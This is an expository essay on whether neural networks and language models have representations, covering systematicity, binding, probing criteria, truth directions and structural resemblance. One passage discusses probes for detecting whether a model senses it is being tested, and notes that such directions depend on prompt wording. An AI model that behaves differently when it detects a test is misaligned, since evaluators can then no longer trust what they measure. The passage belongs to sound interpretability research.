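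Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that parts need not be present in this literal way. Written language is concatenative, meaning that a sentence contains its words. A scheme is functionally compositional if reliable processes can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole, whether or not the whole contains them. Tensor products meet this condition if the roles permit exact recovery. Van Gelder concluded that networks can have compositional representations without having a language of thought, Fodor's name for the Classical system of mental symbols.

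*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) describes an experiment on whether a network can use such structure without first extracting the parts. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into the activity of 13 units. With five words for each of the three positions, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network then learned to turn the compressed form of an active sentence into the compressed form of its passive, without recovering the individual words at any point. After training on 75 pairs, it converted the other 50 correctly, and it did equally well from passive to active.

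The result is limited evidence against the claim that only explicit constituents can support this kind of processing. The compressing network had been trained on all 250 sentences, including the test sentences. The second network had almost certainly been trained on every word in every position, since each word filled a given position in 25 of the 125 sentences. In 1994, Robert Hadley proposed a stricter test that required a network to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never a subject during training. By that standard, Chalmers's network showed only the weakest grade of systematicity. In the same year, Lars Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major defender of the Classical view who had conceded the point in print.

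### Does a symbol system guarantee systematicity?

Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection was that connectionists had shown at most that a network can be systematic, but had not explained why minds always are. They argued that one could just as easily wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent some unrelated thought. Chalmers answered that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He said that what matters is whether the same kind of mind would develop under different conditions, and admitted that connectionists did not yet have a theory of development.

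Kenneth Aizawa and others made a more damaging reply in 1997, arguing that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A program's grammar might allow "John" only before the verb and "Mary" only after it. The program would still manipulate symbols with reusable parts, but it could parse "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". When Fodor and Pylyshyn derive one sentence from the other, they assume that both names are noun phrases and that any noun phrase can fill either place. Their derivation depends largely on this assumption about the grammar, which having constituents is not enough to ensure.

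This leaves the two sides more evenly matched than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought. A Classical theorist has to explain why the mind's grammar treats all names alike, and a connectionist has to explain why training or development produces a network that does. If names move freely between positions in a language, training a network to predict sentences in that language tends to make it treat names alike. The network's history, rather than its design, would then explain its systematicity.

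Chalmers also objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They begin with networks in which one node stands for one thing, then extend their conclusion to distributed networks without exempting those that implement symbol systems, which everyone agrees can be systematic. A defender can reply that the argument was only about systems without Classical constituents. But then the claim that such systems cannot be systematic needs its own support, and Chalmers found little in Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper.

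### How language models keep track of who is who

In the 1990s researchers mostly tested schemes they designed themselves. They can now look in trained language models for constituents that nobody put there. Suppose a user tells a model that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, then asks where Alice lives. The model has to keep track of which person goes with which city, and a list of the four names would not be enough.

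Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), proposed that models attach the same abstract tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. The activity for "Alice" and "Paris" would carry tag 0, and the activity for "Bob" and "Rome" would carry tag 1. To answer the question, the model would look for the city that shares Alice's tag.

A transformer keeps separate activations for each word of its input, so Feng and Steinhardt could move them around. When they exchanged the activations for the two cities, the model still paired Alice with Paris, because the tag had moved with the city. A model that relied on the cities' positions in the text would have switched to Rome. They also changed the tags without changing the names or cities, by adding or subtracting the average difference between one tag and the next. Changing the cities' tags made the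 model swap the pairs, and changing the people's tags as well largely restored them. Models were worse at distinguishing tags that lay close together in activation space.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) complicates this account with evidence from nine models, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. Earlier work had suggested that models find a bound item by its pair's position in the order of pairs. (A tag could record this order and still travel with an activation that someone moves.) The paper found that position works well for pairs near the beginning or end of the input but gives only a vague signal in the middle. Models compensate with two more precise mechanisms. If a model reads "Ann loves pie" and is asked who loves pie, it can find Ann through the word "pie" (the lexical mechanism) or through a pointer to "Ann" itself (the reflexive mechanism).

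These models meet several of the Classical requirements. The activity for "Paris" is present whenever the model has processed the sentence, so Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint about absent constituents is much weaker here than it was against tensor products. One part can change while the other stays the same, and the answer changes accordingly. Even the lexical mechanism looks fairly Classical, since a symbolic program would also search for the sentence containing "pie" and return its subject.

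The positional signal fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's view less well, because a rule for "x loves y" should apply in the same way to the tenth pair in a list as to the first. They could attribute the difference to limited memory, as they did with nested sentences. But the blurring of the signal is a regular part of how the models find the answer, and a theory that mentioned only the rule would not predict when the models rely on the other two mechanisms. The tasks also involve simple pairings, so they don't show whether models bind names in the same way inside nested thoughts, such as Bill's belief that John loves Mary, where the case for constituents is strongest.

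### What would count as implementing symbols?

Fodor and McLaughlin's definition says that a network implements symbols only if its complex representations literally contain their parts. Van Gelder agreed that the Classical view requires this, so he counted tensor products as an alternative to it. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), argues that both sides attach too much importance to notation. Something is a notation for logic if its basic sentences are distinct, each combination of them gives a unique result, and there is a procedure for recovering the parts. Writing symbols next to one another is only one way to meet these conditions. A network that met them, and whose processes responded to the structure, would have a language of thought, though perhaps a new and interesting kind.

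Smolensky's view suggests a stricter test than either of these, which is whether the symbolic description is exact. A computer follows its program at every step unless the hardware fails. In the network with overlapping roles, the activity (1, 0.6) matches neither the pattern for John nor the pattern for Mary. If the network's next step depends on the 0.6, a description in terms of names and roles will get some of its behaviour wrong. The confusion between nearby tags and the vague positional signal suggest that symbols describe binding in language models only approximately. Measuring how good the approximation is requires interventions like those Geiger and colleagues use to compare a network with an algorithm.

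Even if a network exactly matched a symbolic account, that might not settle the argument in Fodor and Pylyshyn's favour. They thought it would, because the network would then matter to psychology no more than the chemistry of neurons does. Chalmers compares them to two imaginary behaviourists who tell the first cognitive scientists that, since conditioning is real, any theory that accounts for it merely implements behaviourism. But the mind does much besides conditioning and combining symbols. A network could implement a symbolic account of sentence structure and still need a different account of perception, memory or judgements of similarity. In the onion example, what the network learned about chimpanzees carried over to gorillas through their shared units. The form of the sentence "chimpanzees like onions" would not have led a symbol system to make that step.

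## Representation as information that the network uses

The dispute about constituents concerned the form of representations. Both sides assumed that some internal states have content, and neither had to explain why a state has one content rather than another. One widely held answer is that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to perform its task. Researchers can use probes to test whether a state carries the information, and interventions to test whether the system uses it.

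### Information and function

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske made this relation the basis of a theory of content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) summarises the definition: a state carries the information that there is a fire only if the probability of a fire is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. Other philosophers have required only that the state raise the probability of a fire.

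Neither definition is enough by itself. On Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so if a state represented whatever information it carried, it could never be wrong. On the weaker definition, a state carries information about too many things. Smoke, for example, raises the probability of dry weather and fire engines as well as fire. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the system's learning period, so it is wrong if it later occurs without that thing.

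Teleological theories replace the learning period with the more general idea of function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander argued that internal states get their content in a similar way. Neander's best-known example is a perceptual state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving things. Toads with this state caught more flies, so on Neander's view its function is to respond to such things, and it represents them as small, dark and moving. This means that a toad that snaps at a rolling pellet has perceived it correctly. Millikan gave more weight to the systems that act on the state. Those systems benefit the toad only when the thing is food, which suggests that the state represents food and that the toad is wrong about the pellet.

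Nicholas Shea describes representations as internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, and that interact in internal processes serving a task or function. Learning, like natural selection, can establish such a function, and Shea holds that the account applies equally to deep neural networks.

### Measuring information

The usual measure is mutual information, which compares how uncertain we are about a property before and after learning the state. Uncertainty here means entropy, H, which we get by multiplying the probability p of each possible value by log2 p, adding up the results and changing the sign. If Z is the property and R the state, then

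I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

where H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once R is known.

Suppose the inputs of the hand-built pair network are always 0 or 1 and all 16 combinations are equally likely. Let Z be whether the first two items differ. They differ in half of the combinations, so the uncertainty about Z, written H(Z), is 1 bit. Unit h1 is 1 only when the first pair is 1, 0, which happens in 4 of the 16 combinations. In those 4, the items always differ, so no uncertainty remains. In the other 12, h1 is 0 and the items differ a third of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.918 bits. The average uncertainty is 12/16 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so h1 carries 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits about Z.

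| State | Information about whether the first pair differs |
|---|---|
| h1 alone | 0.311 bits |
| h1 and h2 together | 1 bit |
| k3 | 1 bit |
| Output | 0 bits |

The output carries no information about Z because each verdict is equally common whether or not the first pair differs. By this measure, k3, the unit in the second hidden layer whose value always equals the first pair's distance, is as good a candidate for representing Z as h1 and h2 together.

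Mutual information is also symmetric. The first pair carries as much information about k3 as k3 carries about the first pair, but nobody would say that the pair represents k3. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that this symmetry would be a problem for a theory of representation that required only information.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophical view into a set of tests. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria:

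- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

A probe tests the first criterion. A large network has too many states to list as we did above, but we can measure a probe's average error on new examples. If we measure the error as cross-entropy, its expected value is an upper bound on H(Z | R). So if a probe has an error of 0.2 bits on a property with 1 bit of entropy, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about that property.

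For the second criterion, Harding proposes an intervention called "ablate", which makes the activations less informative about the property and leaves everything else unchanged. Since nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, Harding uses probes in their place. The intervention must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while probes for other properties still give roughly the same outputs. Which probes are plausible is disputed. If the network uses the information, its performance should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If ablating grammatical number makes the two words equally likely, the model was using number. If the model switches to "was" and "were", the intervention has changed something other than number.

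The third criterion uses an intervention called "correct", which moves the probes' outputs towards the truth. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

### Four cases in the pair network

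When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the later layers of the pair network respond only to whether each pair matches, so four cases cover all 16 inputs. In each case, we can switch a candidate vehicle to the value it would have if a matching first pair didn't match, or a non-matching one did. If the rest of the network uses that vehicle as information about the first pair, the network's answer should change to fit the switched value. The numbers in brackets are the sums at the output unit, and a sum above zero means "different relations".

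| First pair | Second pair | Normal verdict | Verdict that fits the change | After switching k3 alone | After switching h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | same (0) | different | same (−0.99) | different (0.01) |
| matches | differs | different (0.01) | same | same (−0.98) | same (−1.98) |
| differs | matches | different (0.01) | same | different (1) | same (0) |
| differs | differs | same (−1.98) | different | same (−0.99) | different (0.01) |

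Switching k3 produces the verdict that fits the new value in one of four cases, while switching h1 and h2 does so in all four. A probe could not detect this difference, because k3 carries the full bit and so does the pair h1 and h2. Changing k3 alone leaves k1 and k2 at their old values, but changing h1 and h2 changes the whole second layer.

Ablation gives a similar result. If we fix the sum of h1 and h2 at 0.5, halfway between a match and a mismatch, the verdict depends only on the second pair and is right in two of the four cases, no better than guessing. If we fix k3 at 0.5, three of the four verdicts are still right, and the network still distinguishes a matching first pair from a mismatched one when the second pair matches. If we fix k3 at 0, all four verdicts are right. A unit that is always 0 carries no information, so the network can do the whole binary task without information from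 k3.

With a wider range of numbers, the network could not always answer correctly without k3. For the input 5, 1, 2, 4, the distances are 4 and 2, and the correct answer is "same relation". With k3 fixed at 0, the sum at the output unit is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network wrongly answers "different relations". Whether the network needs k3 therefore depends on the task, even though its weights are the same in both tasks.

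The switch of h1 and h2 was an interchange intervention, since the new values could have come from a run on another input. Harding warns that using this method requires assuming what it is supposed to test. Copying a state from an input whose first pair differs shows something about that content only if the state represented the other input correctly and represents everything else as before. We can check both assumptions in the pair network because we know every weight. In a language model, we are often investigating because nobody knows whether such assumptions hold.

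### Why Harding faults null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a popular way to remove information about a property from activations. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, then project every activation onto the probe's null space, the set of directions that don't affect its output. They train a new probe on the projected activations and repeat the process until no linear probe succeeds. If the model then gets worse at its task, they conclude that it was using the property.

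One of Harding's two objections is that the method removes only what linear probes can read. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property. If the later layers also read it nonlinearly, the model's behavior may not change, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the model never used the information.

The other objection is that projection can damage information about other properties. Take an activation of (1, 0.5) in a space of two units. Suppose one probe reads grammatical number with weights (1, 0) and another reads tense with weights (0.6, 0.8), so that both readings are 1. Projecting out the direction for number leaves (0, 0.5), which reduces the number reading to 0 but also reduces the tense reading to 0.4. If the model then performs worse, the cause may be the loss of number or the damage to tense. Changing the activation to (0,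 1.25) instead would have reduced the number reading to 0 and left the tense reading at 1.

If language models use superposition, such overlaps are unavoidable. Projection is also a stronger intervention than Harding's test requires. It makes the linear probes as uncertain as possible, when any increase in uncertainty would be enough, and a smaller change might do less damage. Harding still thinks the method can give a rough indication of what a model uses. One improvement would be to search for a change to the activations while penalising any shift in the outputs of probes for other properties.

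### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R of a system to represent a content z, which Yetman calls a "feature", and leaves open whether they are necessary. The conditions are that R carries information about z, that the system can use this information, that using it enables robust behaviour related to z (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and that R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does with ink depends on the map.

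Unlike Harding, Yetman does not tie representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and a claim about what the map represents should cover all those journeys. This broader approach is useful for predicting what a model will do in a new situation. But k3 shows why Harding's restriction is also useful, since a unit can be dispensable for one range of inputs and necessary for another. Yetman has to decide which inputs count when asking whether behaviour is robust, and admits that the answer depends on the task and the environment.

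Yetman's conditions also need a strict reading. The practical test for the last two is that altering R should make the behaviour related to z "degrade or change in some way". Switching k3 passes that test because it changes one verdict in four, but it fails if the change has to fit R's content, as Yetman requires elsewhere.

Harding and Yetman disagree most sharply about misrepresentation. Harding included it because it is supposed to explain failure. Yetman drops it, objecting that the accuracy of a representation doesn't determine whether its user succeeds. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably fail, and a driver who stays on the highways will succeed with a map that is wrong about all the other streets.

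These examples count against the first version of Harding's paper, which said that failure on an input is "precisely" what misrepresentation explains. The later version calls misrepresentation one source of failure, which is compatible with both maps. The examples also don't show that something could represent without being able to misrepresent. The highway map is wrong about the side streets, and we can call it wrong only because it represents them.

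Harding's test for misrepresentation is less reliable than the criterion because its result can depend on the choice of probe. The pair network gets the input 201, 1, 3, 2 wrong, and raising h3 from 1 to 2 corrects its answer. If a probe becomes more confident of a mismatch as the distance grows, this change also moves the probe closer to the truth, so the test finds that the network had misrepresented the second pair. If the probe is already certain of a mismatch at a distance of 1, the change can't make it more accurate, and the test finds no misrepresentation.

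### A cat or a cat-shaped thing?

Suppose an image classifier has a state that responds to every cat in its training pictures, and everything cat-shaped in those pictures is a cat. Does the state represent cats or cat-shaped things? Williams and colleagues give this as an example of a question that a theory of content has to answer. Measuring information cannot answer it, because within the training pictures the state carries the same amount of information about both. Intervening on the state cannot answer it either, because the effects are the same whichever description is right.

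Harding recommends testing correlated properties with inputs that have one property but not the other. For example, we could show the classifier a cat-shaped cushion. If the state responds, shape is enough to produce the response, but we still don't know whether the response is an error. It would be an error only if the state represents cats rather than cat shapes.

Function might settle whether the network represents cats or a shape. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection, in which the function of a set of weights is whatever they did to reduce the error. The label in our example was "cat", so a response to a cushion would have increased the error if the training pictures had included one. That favours cats, much as Millikan's approach favours food in the toad's case. But the pictures included no cushions, and the weights reduced the error by detecting a shape,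 so Neander's reasoning about the toad would favour the shape. Training rules out many other candidates, such as dogs, but doesn't settle which of these two is represented. Harding accepts that in some cases of this kind there may be no fact about which property a state represents.

Language models add a difficulty, because it is less clear what their training selects for. They first learn to predict text, then go through more training with a different objective, and users give them tasks that nobody trained them for. Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task. That makes the tests usable, but what a state represents then depends partly on what the researcher chooses to explain.

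A system trained to predict words might represent whether what it reads is true, because tracking truth could help it predict. Some critics conclude that such a system cannot represent truth, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, and keeping track of the truth helped them reproduce. Whether any model tracks truth is a question for experiments.

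### The search for a representation of truth

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave a language model true and false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They then trained probes to use the model's activations to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. The probes were highly accurate, and Azaria and Mitchell described the work as extracting the model's beliefs.

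Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. They trained probes of the same kind on LLaMA, a model with 30 billion parameters, and got accuracies between 72% and 97% on six sets of statements. They then tested the probes on negated versions, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

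A probe that detected truth should still have worked when "not" was added to the statements. These probes had probably detected something that coincided with truth in the original statements. They may have detected how strongly the subject and the description are associated, since "Paris" and "capital of France" are associated with or without the "not". Adding negations to the training data removes that coincidence but leaves others. A probe could still detect whether a statement is both true and easy to verify online, or both true and believed by most Westerners, to use Herrmann and Levinstein's examples. Researchers can train and test probes only on statements whose truth is settled, and such statements tend to have these other properties too.

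Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a method that needed no labels. They looked for a direction that classified sentences consistently, giving a statement and its negation opposite answers. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. They argued that consistency is too weak a criterion, because a direction that tracked whether most Westerners believe a statement would also give fairly consistent answers for the statement and its negation.

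Yetman thinks the failures are less damaging than they look. A successful probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if they do so through some other property that correlates with it. Similarly, neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain treats their activity as information about objects. This reply defends the claim that the activations carry information, but it does not show that the model treats that information as information about truth. A lie detector built on the correlated property would fail as soon as that property stopped correlating with truth.

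Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded to the criticism in 2023 with new sets of statements and with interventions. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false, and moved its activations along the supposed truth direction before it answered. This could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so the direction affects the answer in a way that fits its supposed content. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the task required the model to judge truth, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction when it gives advice or writes a story. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction seemed to differ between closely related kinds of statement, such as plain and negated sentences about cities.

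### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires the beliefs we read off to be mostly true where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise they could not help explain why the model does so well. Coherence requires consistent answers across negations, combinations and rephrasings, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not believe that it is both even and odd.

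Uniformity requires that one method of reading the state work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard on practical grounds. A model that tracked truth with a different code for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but we could not read its beliefs on a subject where we did not already know the answers, which is where we would most want to. The different directions that Marks and Tegmark found are weak evidence against uniformity.

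The use criterion requires a model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model is choosing between two similar record players, priced at $50 and $75, for someone who wants to save money. If we shift its state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, it should recommend the $75 one as the cheaper option. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make it predict "is" instead of "are", regardless of context. The effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, since an honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs but say different things.

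Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy and use standards to Harding's first two criteria. They consider the third redundant because a state that represents truth can always assign the wrong truth value. Coherence and uniformity, which have no counterpart in Harding's list, have been the hardest standards for the truth probes to meet.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives another reason to doubt uniformity, based on a different property. It examines directions that are supposed to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the model's average activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from its average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, wrapped them around identical task text and paired each test version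 with each ordinary one, which gave 36 directions for each of ten models.

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Directions built from the same pair of wordings on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The wording could even reverse a conclusion about scale. Across four models of one family, the correlation between model size and the score for sensing a test ranged from −0.82 to 0.94 depending only on how Noël worded the ordinary prompts.

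A cosine of 0.37 is still far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the directions have something in common. It could be a representation of being tested. It could also be some feature of how people phrase tests, since a simple classifier using only the words could almost perfectly separate the two classes Noël used to score the directions.

Noël notes that researchers build some truth directions in the same way, by subtracting one average from another, but did not measure them. If truth directions vary as much with wording as the directions Noël did measure, one built from a single set of prompts would be weak evidence of a general representation of truth, even if it separated true from false statements in that set perfectly. Averaging over more statements would not help, because in Noël's experiments a single task gave almost the same direction as the full set, and the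 variation came from the wording around the task.

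## Representation as structural resemblance

Harding's and Yetman's criteria apply to one internal state at a time. Another tradition holds that states represent as a group, because the relations among them match the relations among the things they represent. On a map of Italy, the dot for Florence lies between the dots for Milan and Rome, just as the city lies between the other two. Printing the map at half size or turning it upside down moves every dot, but the map still represents Italy because the dots keep their arrangement. In a neural network, the dots would be points in activation space, and the relation between them would usually be distance.

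### State-space semantics

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that nearness in a network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view state-space semantics. Churchland later illustrated it with faces. In a simplified version, each face is a point in a three-dimensional space, where one dimension might be nose width, and faces that look alike lie close together. The view would help explain why people largely agree on what is similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

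Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that the view leads to holism about content, on which the content of each thought depends on that of all the thinker's other thoughts. If a point gets its content from its position among all the other points, what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb". Since any two people differ in some of their thoughts, no two people would mean exactly the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they communicate.

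Churchland could reply that communication requires only similar contents. But similarity here means nearness between two points in one space, and Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. They thought that the spaces would need the same dimensions, with the same meanings. Deciding when two dimensions have the same meaning is the original problem again. This problem is just as pressing for networks, because the spaces of a network with three hidden units and one with ten don't even have the same number of dimensions.

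### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accept that a point's relations to other points determine its content, but argue that two spaces can be compared without matching their dimensions. They give two networks the same items, record the hidden units' activity for each item, and calculate the distance between every pair of activity patterns within each network. Then they correlate the two lists of distances.

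Suppose three networks each process a red, a purple and a green sample. Networks A and C have two hidden units, and network B has three.

| Network | Red | Purple | Green | Red to purple | Red to green | Purple to green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (0, 0, 8) | (3, 6, 14) | (8, 4, 0) | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| C | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 5 | 3 | 4 |

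The correlation between A and B is 1 because every distance in B is three times the corresponding distance in A, even though no unit in B behaves like a unit in A. For A and C, we subtract the average distance, 4, from each entry, which gives (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). We then multiply these lists entry by entry and add the results to get −1. Dividing by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths, √2 × √2 = 2, gives a correlation of −0.5. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a network's points does not change these correlations.

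Laakso and Cottrell applied the method to networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had 196,251 distances, one for each pair of samples. They compared four ways of encoding the samples, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species. The "real" encoding gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimals. The "binary" encoding wrote each intensity as an eight-digit binary number, and the "Gaussian" encoding turned it into a bump of activity across five units. Instead of light intensities, the "sequential" encoding used the three digits of the sample's number in a list sorted by colour.

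They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87, and networks with different encodings had correlations above 0.8, except that the sequential networks agreed somewhat less with the rest. In a second experiment, the number of hidden units varied from 3 to 10. The average correlation between networks with the same encoding was 0.93, while the correlation between hidden activity and the input patterns was only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one. (A longer version of the paper, from 2000, compares the rank order of the distances instead.)

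These results are good evidence that networks with different numbers of units can arrange the same items in the same way, but weaker evidence that networks with different "senses" can. Before training, the real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential inputs were arranged quite differently, and in the second experiment the correlation between real and sequential networks was just 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which pushes samples of the same colour together however the inputs are encoded.

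### What Fodor and Lepore could still object

Churchland called the result a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answers a different question. They distinguished a network's activation space, whose dimensions are units, from a space of meanings, whose dimensions are properties such as the width of a nose. They argued that a method for matching states across brains of different sizes also matches their contents only if similar brain states have similar contents, and that Churchland had given no argument for this.

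The reply only partly applies to Laakso and Cottrell, because they don't assign a meaning to any unit. But two networks can have matching distances without representing the same things. If a network that processes three musical notes happened to place them 3, 4 and 5 apart, its correlation with network A could be 1, but nobody would conclude that it represents colours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such cases by labelling each point with the sample that produced it, so a point's content depends partly on what causes it.

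Fodor and Lepore's question to Churchland about dimensions also arises here. If a causal link to red things is enough to make one state represent red, why not explain all content that way and ignore distances? One possible answer comes from the map, where the names printed beside the dots show which cities the dots stand for, and the spacing shows how far apart those cities are. Similarly, causal links could determine which colours the points stand for, while the distances represent how the colours are related.

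Fodor and Lepore also asked how much two people's beliefs can differ before their concepts stop being similar. For example, do two people have similar concepts of Nebraska if one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara? *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses this problem, which arises whenever individuals have learned different things. The colour experiments could not test it, because every network learned the same labels for the same samples.

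Fodor and Lepore doubted that similarity of content could replace sameness of content, even if similarity could be measured across minds. We can explain why someone goes to a shop by saying that she wants a diamond and believes the shop sells diamonds. The explanation fails if her belief is about something similar, such as imitation diamonds. Things are always similar in some respect, and what people do can depend on which respect it is.

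The same problem affects the measurements. Neuroscientists now compare brains with networks using representational similarity analysis, a close relative of Laakso and Cottrell's method. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how it can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanisms. Suppose all the animals in a set of photographs are furry and all the vehicles are shiny. A network that responds to shape and one that responds to texture will both separate animals from vehicles, so the distances between responses to different photographs in one network will correlate with those in the other.

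### How cheap is resemblance?

The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that some structural match always exists between two sets of the same size. For example, we can pair three neurons with the cities of Milan, Florence and Rome in any way we like. If we then say that one neuron "outranks" another whenever its city lies further north, the outranking relation mirrors the north–south order of the cities. The same method works for any relation and any number of items, so if this kind of resemblance were enough for representation, any set would represent every other set of the same size.

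The trick depends on inventing a relation to suit the case. If we commit beforehand to distance in activation space, we can choose only the pairing, but with just three items even that is too much freedom. Networks A and C had a correlation of −0.5, but if we pair A's red, purple and green with C's green, red and purple, the correlation is 1. For any two sets of three points, if the distances within each set are all different, some pairing puts them in the same order.

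A match quickly becomes harder to find as the number of items grows. Four points have six distances, which can be ranked by size in 720 ways, but there are only 24 ways to pair four points with four others. If every ranking is equally likely, a pairing that matches the ranking exactly exists in one case out of 30. For five points, it exists in one case out of 30,240. Loose matches are easier to find than exact ones, so researchers still need to compare a modest correlation with chance. The objection therefore defeats the claim that any structural match is enough, but it has much less force once something other than the researcher's choice determines the relation and the pairing.

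### Structure that the system exploits

Philosophers who defend structural representation have tried to say which relations among the vehicles, the physical states that do the representing, count. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, in 2004, required physical relations among the vehicles to preserve relations among the things represented. This excludes relations invented for the purpose, but it still allows a case described by Nicholas Shea. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might happen to mirror some relation in the world. The shades would meet the requirement because they are physical, even though nothing in the brain responds to them.

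Shea concludes that the system has to exploit the structure, which means that its processing must be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and that the matching structure in the world must matter to its task. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that the resemblance itself must help cause success, so that a less accurate internal map would make its user fail more often. Gładziejewski had earlier proposed that a representation should also be usable when its target is absent, and that the system should be able to detect errors in the representation.

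The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations excite one another strongly. The pattern of connections between cells therefore resembles the layout of the surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest path to a goal before the rat sets off.

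Distance in activation space doesn't automatically pass Shea's test. In the hand-built pair network, we can multiply the weights into h1 and h2 by ten and divide the weights out of them by ten without changing the output for any input. But this does change the distances between the first hidden layer's patterns for the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. In the original network, the first two patterns are 1.41 apart, and each is 1 away from the third. After the change, the first pattern is 10.05 away from the second and 10 away from the third, while the second and third are still 1 apart. The correlation between the old and new distances is only 0.5. Since the output is the same, the later layers don't use plain distance, so Laakso and Cottrell's method can measure a structure that the network does not exploit.

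### Can a language model have a map of the world?

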